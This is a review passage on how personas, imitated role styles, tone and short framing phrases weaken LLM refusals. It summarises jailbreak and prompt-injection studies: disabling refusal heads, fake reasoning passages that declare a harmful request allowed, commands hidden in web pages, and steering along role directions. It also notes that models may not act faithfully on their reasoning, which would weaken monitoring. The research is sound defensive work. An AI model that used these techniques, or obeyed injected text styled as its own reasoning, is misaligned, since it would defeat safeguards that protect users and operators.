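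A search produced these strings, and they have no style, character or meaning that a reader would recognise. They show that a short span can dominate the end of a prompt, but not that a persona does. The comparison gives some evidence that personas don't, since formatting instructions and the handcrafted jailbreak scored much lower. A jailbreak in plain language can evidently work without dominating in this sense.

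### The same wrapper can have opposite effects on different heads

The dominance score measures how much a span contributes, but not whether it pushes towards or away from refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the refusal direction back through the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B and scored how far each head pushed towards refusal at the end of the instruction. They compared plain harmful requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

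Some attention heads, mainly in early layers, pushed the model towards refusing the plain request but did so much less when the request came with an attack. The researchers divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens and found that the drop came from the attack text, not the request. Other heads, in the middle layers, kept pushing towards refusal even when the attack succeeded. A single dominance figure for the whole prompt would not show this difference.

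Suppressing eight of the early heads raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 0% to over 95%. That is enough to defeat refusal, though Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways. They conclude that the model still represents the harm but fails to act on it. The middle-layer heads complicate this conclusion slightly because they responded even more strongly to the attack text than to the request. Some of them may be detecting the odd wording of an attack instead of the harm in the request. Automated methods produced most of the attacks, so the result may not apply to prompts that use a persona or verse.

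### How a persona combines with a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied personas directly, though only with harmless tasks. The question was whether a model represents "as a doctor, review this plan" as a doctor's contribution plus a plan-review contribution, or as something that depends on the particular combination. Each test used four prompts: a neutral persona with a neutral task (BB), the persona with a neutral task (XB), a neutral persona with the task (BY), and both together (XY). Writing h for the residual stream at one layer and position, the effects are

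persona effect = h_XB − h_BB
task effect = h_BY − h_BB

If the two simply add up, the residual stream for the full prompt should be close to

h_XY ≈ h_BB + persona effect + task effect

Suppose the baseline is (1, 1), the persona alone gives (3, 1) and the task alone gives (1, 4). The effects are then (2, 0) and (0, 3), and adding both to the baseline gives a prediction of (3, 4) for the combination. Any difference between this prediction and the real vector is an interaction between persona and task.

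Xu tested the prediction by substituting it for the real vector at the last prompt token or one of the first two answer tokens, then measuring the KL divergence over the next ten tokens. KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their normal values. Zero means no change, and Xu treats anything below about 0.1 as nearly clean. On Gemma-2-2B, with 12 combinations of short personas and tasks, the median divergence at the last prompt token was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. At layer 14, the median was only 0.049 at the first answer token and 0.060 at the second. A larger set of 48 combinations with longer personas gave a similar pattern, as did two small Qwen models.

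So the two effects are nearly additive in the early and middle layers, at the point where the answer begins. If the same held for harmful requests, a persona would shift the refusal signal by about the same amount whatever the request. Suppose a model refuses when the signal is above 4, and a persona subtracts 2. The model would answer a borderline request whose signal dropped from 5 to 3, but still refuse a blatant one whose signal dropped from 9 to 7. The persona would work on some requests and not others, even though it lowered the signal by the same amount for both. Nobody has shown this for refusal, but it would be easy to test with the same four-prompt design.

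The study's second result makes the first look less impressive. Xu had the models write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations and counted how often the answer contained a word typical of the persona, such as "reliability" for an engineer.

| Condition | Answers with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Additive prediction substituted at the last prompt token | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
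| Persona effect subtracted at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Persona text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Subtracting the persona effect at the last prompt token made almost no difference, while deleting the persona text removed nearly all the persona words. The vector at that token therefore isn't the main source of the persona in a longer answer. This also means the additive prediction was almost certain to pass this test, since even a vector without the persona passed it. The low divergence in early layers may arise simply because the later layers can still use the persona text to correct errors from the substitution.

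Xu also tried replacing the persona text with its vector. Without the text, the median divergence from the normal answer was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 reduced this to 2.84. Inserting the real vector from the full prompt reduced it to 2.64, so even a perfect copy at one position and layer closed only about 13% of the gap. Inserting the prediction at several layers at once did no better.

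The model probably keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. Xu inferred this from the failed replacements and didn't measure attention. The persona words may also exaggerate the effect, because Xu chose them from the persona descriptions and the model can produce some of them by copying. Xu is the study's only author and tested only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

A persona of a few words can influence a long answer without making up a large share of the vector at the start of the answer, because the model can reread the persona at every step. The model can also reread the rest of the prompt, including a long procedure, so rereading explains how a short cue lasts but gives no reason to think that it outweighs longer text.

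### A few heads that carry persona and style

If persona information reaches the answer through attention, particular attention heads must carry it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues looked for these heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Steering at the Source* (2026). They used six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), humour, passion and a defeatist character they call "loser". They built a persona vector for each trait from contrasting system prompts, then compared the vectors at different points in the network.

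The direction of the persona vector changed abruptly at one attention block, usually in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. The researchers scored each head in that block by how much it contributed to the block's persona vector, using a calculation close to the dominance score. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits. The researchers call these style modulation heads.

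To test whether the trait depends on these heads, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen a system prompt that asked for the trait and set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. The trait largely disappeared, while removing random heads did not have this effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Xu had subtracted the persona at a single position with almost no effect, whereas Izawa and colleagues disabled the heads throughout the prompt and the answer. The difference is consistent with the model reading the persona repeatedly, though the two studies used different models and personas.

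Steering only the heads also usually produced a stronger trait while keeping the text coherent. Adding a strong persona vector to the residual stream often makes the text incoherent, and Izawa and colleagues suspect this is because the residual stream carries everything else the model is computing. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, then compared the highest average trait score each method reached while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the residual stream after the MLP reached 17.8, while steering only the three heads reached 60.7. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

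All three exceptions in Llama involved strengthening evil, sycophancy or hallucination, for which steering the residual stream just after attention worked better. These are the traits closest to a harmful persona. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers involve more than style and depend on wider circuits. They did not measure refusals, so it is unclear whether disabling the heads would stop a persona jailbreak. The heads were also less concentrated in two larger models, appearing in several layers.

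For five of the six traits, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the text was already rated incoherent. MMLU questions require short factual answers, which a model can apparently still give when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. A stable benchmark score is weak evidence in any steering study that the intervention left the model intact, so researchers also need to check the text itself.

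### Pressure from the answer so far

Once a model starts to write, its own words become part of its input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, observed this in a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that disguised the subject of a harmful request. They used attribution graphs, which trace how interpretable features in the network lead to a particular output token. The model began to comply, then declined at the start of its next sentence.

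Partway through the first sentence, the model's features for harmful requests were already active, but it also tended to finish the explanation. At one early point, the chance of switching to a refusal was about 5%. A few words later, the model was very likely to continue until the end of the sentence or clause. The researchers think that the need to stay grammatical and consistent with the earlier words delayed the refusal, and that starting a new sentence gave the model a chance to refuse.

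Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the opposite case in informal follow-up work. The same model began to refuse a harmless safety question written with oddly spaced letters, then finished the sentence by declining to help with something dangerous that the user hadn't asked for. When the researchers suppressed the model's refusal features, the sentence ended with an accurate description of the question instead.

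These are single cases, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, although an important step in the jailbreak seemed to involve changes in attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention patterns to the graphs.

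A cue that changes the first few words of an answer could affect the answer more than its share of the prompt suggests, because the model tends to continue the way it started. It doesn't always do so, since some roleplay answers in Bosco and Srinivasan's study opened with a disclaimer and then complied.

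## Text that sounds like a different speaker

A chat model receives the system prompt, the user's messages, fetched web pages and its own earlier answers as one long string of tokens. Role tags mark whether each part comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify the speaker mostly from the style of the text and give the tag much less weight. If they are right, a passage can gain the authority of a trusted source just by sounding like one, without naming anyone or describing a character.

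### The authority of each role

Developers train models to rank the roles, so that system text outranks the user and the user outranks tools.

| Role | What the text is | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's standing instructions | Follow it, even against the user |
| User | Messages from the person | Follow it within the system's limits |
| Reasoning | The model's own working before it answers | Trust it and act on its conclusions |
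| Assistant | The model's visible answers | Treat it as the model's own words |
| Tool | Web pages, files and program output | Use it as information, but don't obey it |

Chat software normally inserts the tags as reserved tokens and cleans up any imitation that a user types, so an attacker can't forge a tag but can imitate another speaker's writing. In a prompt injection, text from a low-authority source gains the authority of a higher one. In the usual example, an agent (a model that can run tools) reads a command hidden in a web page and carries it out as if the user had asked. Some jailbreaks do this too, such as a user's message that imitates a system prompt.

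A model could resist an injected command by recognising that the command came from a tool, or by recognising a kind of attack it saw in training. Ye and colleagues point out that only the first defence would work against unfamiliar wording. Counting refusals can't show which defence a model uses, so they looked at its activations.

### Probes trained on identical text

Real conversations are poor training data for a probe that detects roles. Users mostly ask questions and reasoning mostly sounds like analysis, so the probe could learn to identify roles by style rather than by tag. Any later finding that style affects the probe would then be circular.

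Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapping every passage in each of the five role tags, which gave about 1,250 sequences. The words were identical across the five versions. The researchers also added filler text so that position in the prompt would not give the role away. They recorded the model's activations only at the tokens of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves, and trained a linear probe to predict which tag surrounded each token:

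P(role | h) = exp(w_role·h + b_role) / sum of exp(w·h + b) over all roles

Suppose the weighted sums are 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for the other three roles. The probability of reasoning is then e³ / (e³ + e¹ + 3) ≈ 20.1 / 25.8, or 78%. This probability is the token's reasoning score, which the paper calls CoTness, after "chain of thought". The user, system, assistant and tool scores are calculated the same way.

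The scores add up to 100%, and there is no option for "none of these". A high reasoning score therefore means that the token's vector resembles text inside reasoning tags more than text inside the other tags. It doesn't measure how firmly the model attributes the text to itself.

### A conversation about tomatoes

Ye and colleagues took a harmless chat in which a beginner asks how to grow tomatoes and ran it through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored as its original role at the middle layer.

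| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's answers, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column is a check on the probe, which identified the roles even though it had never seen a conversation in training. The other two columns are more surprising, because the probe had learned only the difference that tags make, yet removing the tags barely changed its readings. Reasoning tagged as user text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user. In this model, reasoning-style writing evidently affects the activations in much the same way as a reasoning tag, but more strongly.

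To test whether this held beyond one chat, Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and had each of four models write its own replies. They measured the user score of those messages twice, once with the correct tags and once with the whole conversation inside tool tags.

| Model | User score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
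| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user scores in the middle column stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas they would have been near zero if the tags had determined them. The tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points but did not override the style at any depth in the network. Text in the style of the model's own answers was affected even less, and still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text inside tool tags.

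A high user score inside a tool tag can be correct, since a web page may contain a chat transcript and the model needs to track who said what. The probe could also be measuring what kind of text the model predicts will come next, rather than who is speaking, because a reasoning tag and a paragraph in reasoning style both lead the model to predict more text in that style. The safety implications depend on whether the model also gives text the authority of the role whose style it matches.

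### Style against argument

Ye and colleagues tested this by adding passages to harmful requests. The passages imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models from 2025 answered between 0% and 4% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests without the passages. Adding them raised the average attack success rate to about 60%. The rate was above 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family.

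Newer closed models mostly resist this attack. Charles Ye (charlescye online) suspects that heavy training against attacks has made models give less weight to their own reasoning, and he thinks the added resistance isn't worth it. Such models may not act faithfully on their reasoning, which would make the written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

The researchers then changed either the argument or the style. When they replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the average success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. When they had a language model rewrite the passages in ordinary prose without changing the content, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

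These results are strong evidence that style mattered more than argument. One test changed the argument and kept the style roughly the same, and the other did the reverse. Ruining the argument reduced the effect by 3 points, while removing the style reduced it by 51. If the passages had worked by persuasion, the absurd reasons should have failed, and a plain restatement of the good reasons should have stayed mostly effective. Extra text alone can't explain the effect, since the rewritten passages were still a paragraph long and still said that the request was allowed.

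The reasons given in the passages hardly mattered, but the claim of permission itself may have, since the absurd and plausible passages both made it. Rewriting a passage in ordinary prose can also change its emphasis, its repetition and how firmly it states the conclusion. The paper does not report people's ratings of whether the two versions meant the same thing, and absurd reasons were not tested in ordinary prose.

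A finer experiment on gpt-oss-20b changed one aspect of the style at a time:

| Change to the passage | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All stylistic features | 20% | 10% |

The starting rate of 61% doesn't match the rate above 80% that the paper reports elsewhere for this model. The 61% may be the average for all six models, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. The paper's main analysis also gives fully rewritten passages a reasoning score of 29%. The order of the drops is still informative. Sentence structure, which runs through the whole passage, mattered most, but replacing a single phrase also made a large difference.

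That phrase is the closest example here of a short cue with a large effect. In the main comparison between style and argument, the style was spread over a paragraph and the competing versions were about equally long. The comparison therefore shows that form can outweigh content, but it doesn't show whether short text outweighs long text.

Warning models to look out for imitated reasoning did little to stop the attack. In the discussion of *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, an informal account of the work, the team describes a quick test of a system prompt with this warning. On another set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate stayed at 96% for gpt-oss-20b and fell from 97% to 92% for gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% for o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but failed to apply it to the imitated passage. Another commenter objected that only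 larger models seem able to notice when someone has tampered with their words, so the warning might work better on them.

### System text fades with position

For system text, the strongest cue was position. Ye and colleagues removed all the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, at the 100th token. Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from then on. Despite its tag, the real system prompt scored only about 5%, much the same as the untagged text just before it.

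The score also dropped quickly when the system prompt was in its normal place at the start. The probe can't have learned to link position with role from its own training data, where every role appeared at the same positions. The model presumably learned that link from chats in which system text nearly always comes first.

This could explain why system prompts tend to lose priority as they get longer, which Ye and colleagues cite from earlier work. The model would represent the later parts of a long set of instructions less and less as system text, even though they are inside the same tag. A rule near the end would then have less authority than one near the beginning, and a conflicting cue elsewhere in the prompt could override it more easily.

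The researchers also tested whether the scores predict behaviour when instructions conflict. They used 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave incompatible instructions, and predicted from the activations whether the model would follow the user. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model followed the user ranks above one where it followed the system, so 0.5 is chance. The ratio of system score to user score had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

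So the scores give some indication of which instruction the model will follow, and the length of the prompt gives much less. The experiment did not test length directly by varying the length of one set of instructions and measuring how often the model obeyed it. It also covered only one model, and Ye and colleagues note that training on system prompts differs a lot between models. Long instructions can work in some settings. In the study of famous names, three of the four detailed rubrics cancelled the effect of the name on grades.

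### Does role confusion cause the compliance?

The first evidence for a causal link was correlational. Ye and colleagues pooled 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half with reasoning-style passages and half with the rewritten versions, and grouped them by reasoning score. Success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But the reasoning-style passages succeeded far more often than the rewritten ones, so much of this rise would appear even if the score only reflected which version was used. Showing that the score itself matters would require it to predict success among passages of the same style.

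A second experiment avoids rewriting. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages under 212 different labels, some of which attributed it to the user and others to a tool or to the assistant. Across 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate the score from the claim in the label:

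z = −2.16 + 6.01 × (user score) + 0.84 (if the label claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)
probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a command is labeled as the assistant's, its predicted success rate rises from about 28% at a user score of 0.2 to about 81% at a score of 0.6. The score therefore helps predict success even when the label is the same.

The association also appears in newer models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B and measured how much injected text resembled system text. On Qwen, the score separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.82, and failed attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.63. The gap on Gemma was small (0.80 against 0.76). On Qwen, a detector trained to spot injections showed the opposite pattern, with 0.64 for successful attacks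 and 0.90 for failed ones, perhaps because obvious attacks are easy both to detect and to resist. Gupta and Tembey call their adapted probe exploratory and warn that differences in wording or length could account for some of these results.

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), rebuilt the reasoning-style experiment with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. The main effects were in the same direction as in the original. Mogford then asked whether what the probe measures affects the model's behavior or only correlates with the real cause.

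Two observations suggest that the reasoning score reflects a passage's style but doesn't itself cause jailbreaks to succeed. About 95% of the difference between the activations for styled and rewritten passages lay outside the directions that the probe uses for roles. When Mogford held the style fixed, the reasoning score no longer predicted success.

Neither observation is decisive. Rewriting a paragraph changes nearly every word, so most of the difference in activations could be irrelevant to compliance, and the remaining 5% could still contain the cause. If the figure is a share of squared length, 5% is also a lot for four dimensions, since four random dimensions out of thousands would capture well under 1%. The loss of prediction within a style was observed on only 16 harmful requests, and the score varies little once style is held fixed.

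Mogford also steered the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction, which changed the score but not the success rate. Even with the scores matched at about 0.93, rewritten passages succeeded 25% of the time and styled ones 75%. Steering along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones also had little effect. It lowered the rates from 25% to 19% and from 75% to 62%, which with 16 requests are changes of one and two answers. The steering was apparently too weak to change the decision along any direction, so its failure along the reasoning direction is little evidence that the score doesn't affect success.

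Activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, was strong enough to change the results. Replacing the styled passages' activations with those of their rewritten versions cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. However, a random change of the same size cut it just as much, and amplifying only the role part of the difference between the two sets of activations did no better than amplifying a random part. Mogford concluded that neither tool could settle the question.

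Ye replied that he agreed with much of this analysis. He wrote that the probe's directions measure the model's internal sense of role further downstream. He said the paper claimed that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed, but never that these directions were the causal ones. He added that the team's own steering had looked good at first but proved unreliable.

Ye bases his causal claim on the labels, which he compares to instrumental variables in economics. An instrument shifts a suspected cause from outside, so researchers can see whether the outcome shifts too. Here the label changes the user score while the command stays the same. The model's compliance can't affect the score, because the researchers measure the score before the model answers. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with the real role tags, respond to a false label and lead to compliance. Ye argues that such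 a factor would be the role or part of it. He concedes that the reasoning-style experiment is harder to defend, because rewriting changes many things at once.

The argument narrows the possibilities, but an instrument is valid only if it affects the outcome solely through the suspected cause. A label might also make a command look more like something to carry out and less like something to report, without changing who seems to have written it. Whether this effect counts as part of the role is partly a matter of definition.

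Participants in a July 2026 research programme later ran a steering experiment that used the labels instead of the reasoning style. They gave gpt-oss-20b the same hidden command under a user label and under a tool label, and used the difference between its average activations on the command's tokens as a steering vector. They then added the vector at layer 11 to a tool-labelled command. As they increased the strength, the user score at layer 14 rose to nearly 100%, and attack success rose from almost 0% to almost 80%. Steering a user-labelled command in the opposite direction reduced attack success to nearly 0%.

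Each strength had 50 attempts, so a rate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, and the change is too large to be noise. This is the best evidence so far that the model's representation of the command, and not just the visible label, controls whether it complies. But the vector contains everything the label changed at those tokens, so it doesn't isolate the role from other differences, such as how much the text looks like an instruction. The experiment also doesn't explain the reasoning-style attack, because nobody has found a reliable steering vector for that style.

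Part of the difficulty may be that a model represents a role in places where changing it has no effect. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave models the same command as a request to carry out and as a note to summarise. Probes could tell the two apart even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks (AUC 0.92 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). For a separate test on Qwen, they took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and replaced only the part of one prompt's activation that lies along the role direction d:

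h′ = h + ((h_donor − h)·d)d

If h = (1, 5), h_donor = (4, 2) and d = (1, 0), replacing h's component along d with the donor's gives (4, 5). In layers 8 to 16, this replacement never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe could already detect the role by that depth. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while replacing everything except the role component changed it in only 4% to 7%.

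Depth can't fully explain Mogford's result, because the successful steering was at layer 11 of the same model. The late effect also appeared even though both prompts in each pair were genuine instructions and differed only in the tool they called for, so the "role" direction in those layers probably also carries information about the model's next action.

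## Tone, short framing phrases and verse

Wording can also vary while the speaker stays the same. A user may sound frightened or polite, open with a remark about urgency, or write the whole request in verse. Researchers can test such changes on many models because they need only the models' answers, so the behavioural evidence is broader than for personas or role tags. Very little of this evidence is accompanied by measurements of the models' internal processing.

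### Eleven tones

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful prompts from the MultiJail, JailbreakHub and HarmBench collections in eleven tones, including fearful, curious, scolding and threatening. For each tone, they used fixed templates and also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompts freely, with instructions to keep the meaning. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers of 16 models.

The largest rise was in Llama-3.2-3B, which gave harmful answers to 7.0% of the original HarmBench prompts and 64.5% of the free rewrites. Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4-mini both rose only from 1.5% to 7.0%, and Grok 4 barely changed on JailbreakHub (9.0% to 9.6%). Larger models were not always safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the HarmBench rate for free rewrites fell from 74.0% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest, but Llama-3.3-70B reached 63.0% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B only 19.5%.

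Averaging the published rates over all 16 models gives these attack success rates, in percent:

| Prompt | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 32.1 | 10.4 |
| Tone added by template | 19.8 | 45.4 | 19.8 |
| Tone added by free rewrite | 28.8 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Free rewrite, then neutralised | 7.6 | 5.7 | 11.0 |

The two middle rows probably exaggerate the effect of tone. Panda and Rai seem to count a rewritten request as answered if it succeeded in any of the eleven tones, whereas each original prompt had only one try. If each try had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of eleven would succeed 36% of the time.

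Their separate results for each tone are much lower. On HarmBench, only the curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%) tones succeeded more often than the original prompts, which averaged 10.4%. Polite and flattering requests reached 7.8% and 7.3%, while threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive ones stayed below 3%. On JailbreakHub, every tone succeeded far less often than the original wording. The rates by tone may pool templates with free rewrites, which would lower them somewhat, but they give little support to the idea that an emotional tone generally weakens refusal.

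A fearful tone seems to have changed which requests succeeded more than it changed how many did. Fearful prompts had a 13.2% success rate on HarmBench, and 9.7 points of that came from prompts that had failed in their original wording. The other 3.5 points came from prompts that had already worked, so about 7% of all prompts must have worked in their original wording but failed in the fearful version.

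The three most successful tones also suggest a reason for asking. Panda and Rai define the curious tone as presenting the request as a search for knowledge, which gives it a purpose as well as a style. Anger and scolding suggest no comparable reason. The researchers attribute the difference to models learning in training to associate some tones with cooperative answers, but an implied innocent purpose could produce the same ranking.

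### Taking the tone out again

As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each styled prompt in neutral language before passing it to the target model. On HarmBench, this reduced the average success rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, almost exactly the rate for the original prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate fell from 64.5% to 21.0%, which removed most but not all of the increase from styling.

Panda and Rai take these reductions as causal evidence that style drives the attacks. The HarmBench averages fit that explanation, because removing an added tone should return the rate to where it started. But on JailbreakHub the average fell to 5.7%, far below the 32.1% for the original prompts, so neutralising must have removed something besides the added tone. JailbreakHub collects jailbreak prompts from real use, so the originals may have contained tricks that the neutral versions dropped.

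Errors by the judge, GPT-4.1, probably don't explain the rises. Two people labelled 400 answers to the original HarmBench prompts. Compared with their labels, GPT-4.1 missed a harmful answer in 6.0% of cases and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. But this check didn't include answers to restyled prompts, which GPT-4.1 might judge differently. Panda and Rai also didn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

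### Phrases of about eight words

Rewriting a prompt in a new tone changes most of its words. Researchers can avoid this by putting a fixed phrase in front of a request and leaving the request itself unchanged. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such phrases, averaging eight words, and sorted them into 13 strategies, including urgency, guilt, claims of authority and appeals to past favours.

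Geng and colleagues gave each model two harmless instructions that contradicted each other, for example to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it. They put the phrase before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed. They used contradictory instructions because models almost always follow a single harmless one, so a phrase could hardly increase compliance. They avoided harmful requests because refusal training makes them hard to compare across models. They tested five open models on 50 pairs of instructions, each in both orders.

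Without a framing phrase, the models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. With one, they followed only the framed instruction in 27% of cases for Mistral-7B and up to 64% for the Qwen models. Some of this effect did not depend on the phrase's meaning, since nonsense text of similar length in the same place led the Qwen models to follow only the second instruction in 42.1% of cases, about two-thirds of their rate with real phrases. Real phrases raised the rate by 43% to 233% relative to nonsense, depending on the model.

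The best ten phrases reached 74% to 85%, and the worst ten stayed below 11%. Appeals to past favours, claims of authority and direct orders to put the task first worked best. The least effective phrases were hypotheticals and claims that other assistants had already agreed. The phrases ranked similarly across models (Kendall's W was 0.84, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

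A direct order to put one task first is an instruction about which task to do, so its success is unsurprising. An appeal to past favours is better evidence that framing has an effect, because it doesn't include an instruction about priority. In both cases, though, the model was choosing between two short instructions that it was otherwise equally likely to follow. The experiment therefore shows that eight words can determine which of the two it follows, but doesn't test whether they can outweigh a long procedure or refusal training.

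An informal experiment with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, suggests that the ranking does not hold for refusals. The experimenter put one of nine sentences before each request and ran the benchmark 16 times on six open models, two each from OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how six of the sentences changed compliance compared with the same requests with nothing added.

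| Opening sentence | gpt-oss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an expert's voice | −30.0% | +18.5% | +40.5% |
| Stay calm and take a breath | −27.6% | +5.7% | −9.2% |
| Offer something in return | −34.0% | +5.6% | −8.6% |
| Urgency | −34.2% | −18.6% | −2.5% |
| Flattery | −33.4% | −13.9% | −14.9% |
| Threat to end the session | −34.0% | −13.1% | −36.3% |

These are relative changes, so a compliance rate of 20% that falls by 30% becomes 14%. Urgency and flattery lowered compliance in all three families, but the relative standard error was about 18%, so many of the smaller changes could be noise. Offering something in return had no clear effect on Llama or Qwen and reduced compliance in gpt-oss, although a similar strategy was one of the strongest in the contest between harmless instructions.

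Only the expert sentence reliably increased compliance across the models as a whole. It assigns the model a character, so it is a very short model persona rather than a tone. It had the opposite effect on gpt-oss, where all nine sentences lowered compliance by 28% to 41%. A threat, a compliment and advice to breathe have little in common, so gpt-oss may have been reacting to any unrelated opening sentence. The experiment had no nonsense-text control to test this, and it used the larger gpt-oss model as the judge.

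### A framing that changes the purpose

A phrase about the user's situation can change what the user seems to want. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to deflect claims with one of three rhetorical fallacies: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) or red herring (changing the subject). The 80 claims ranged from plain facts, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", to contested policies and falsehoods. Kanke combined each claim with 15 prompts in seven framings and collected five answers to each combination from each model, nearly 24,000 in all.

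Two language models judged the answers without seeing the prompt or the name of the model that wrote them. They agreed on 98.9% of refusals, but Kanke had no human labels to check their judgments against. The table gives the refusal rates in percent.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
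| The same, for a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The same, to manipulate an opponent | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, as a debate coach's example | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Free choice of the three fallacies | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Deflection with no fallacy named | 67.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| The same, for a political campaign | 72.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A five-word sentence saying that the user is running a political campaign raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate on requests for named fallacies from 32.8% to 100%. DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused under any framing, so the cue's effect depends heavily on whether the model already treats such requests as a problem.

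The coaching frame cut refusals to 0.6% or less in every model. In this frame, the model plays a debate coach who gives students an example to help them recognise manipulation, so the role, the purpose and the product all change. The answers also changed, and between 89.2% and 99.1% of them included the name of the fallacy they contained. A person might reasonably supply a labelled example for a lesson but refuse to write an unlabelled remark for use against an opponent.

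The coaching frame therefore changes part of the request's goal. Kanke accepts that the framings vary role, output format, target and stated intent together, and attributes the effect to the structure of the request as a whole. The frame can still be a weakness, because the model can't check the stated purpose and a user could delete the label. But the near-zero refusal rate doesn't show that a change of style alone defeats refusal training.

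The free-choice framing gives no purpose for the request, yet it reduced refusals almost as much. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most plain requests for an ad hominem. When it could choose among the three fallacies, it usually chose an ad hominem anyway, though 75.5% of its free-choice answers included disclaimers strong enough to undercut the answer. The user's apparent aim is the same in the plain and free-choice requests, so this is better evidence that the form of a request matters.

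### How much the content mattered in *DeflectBench*

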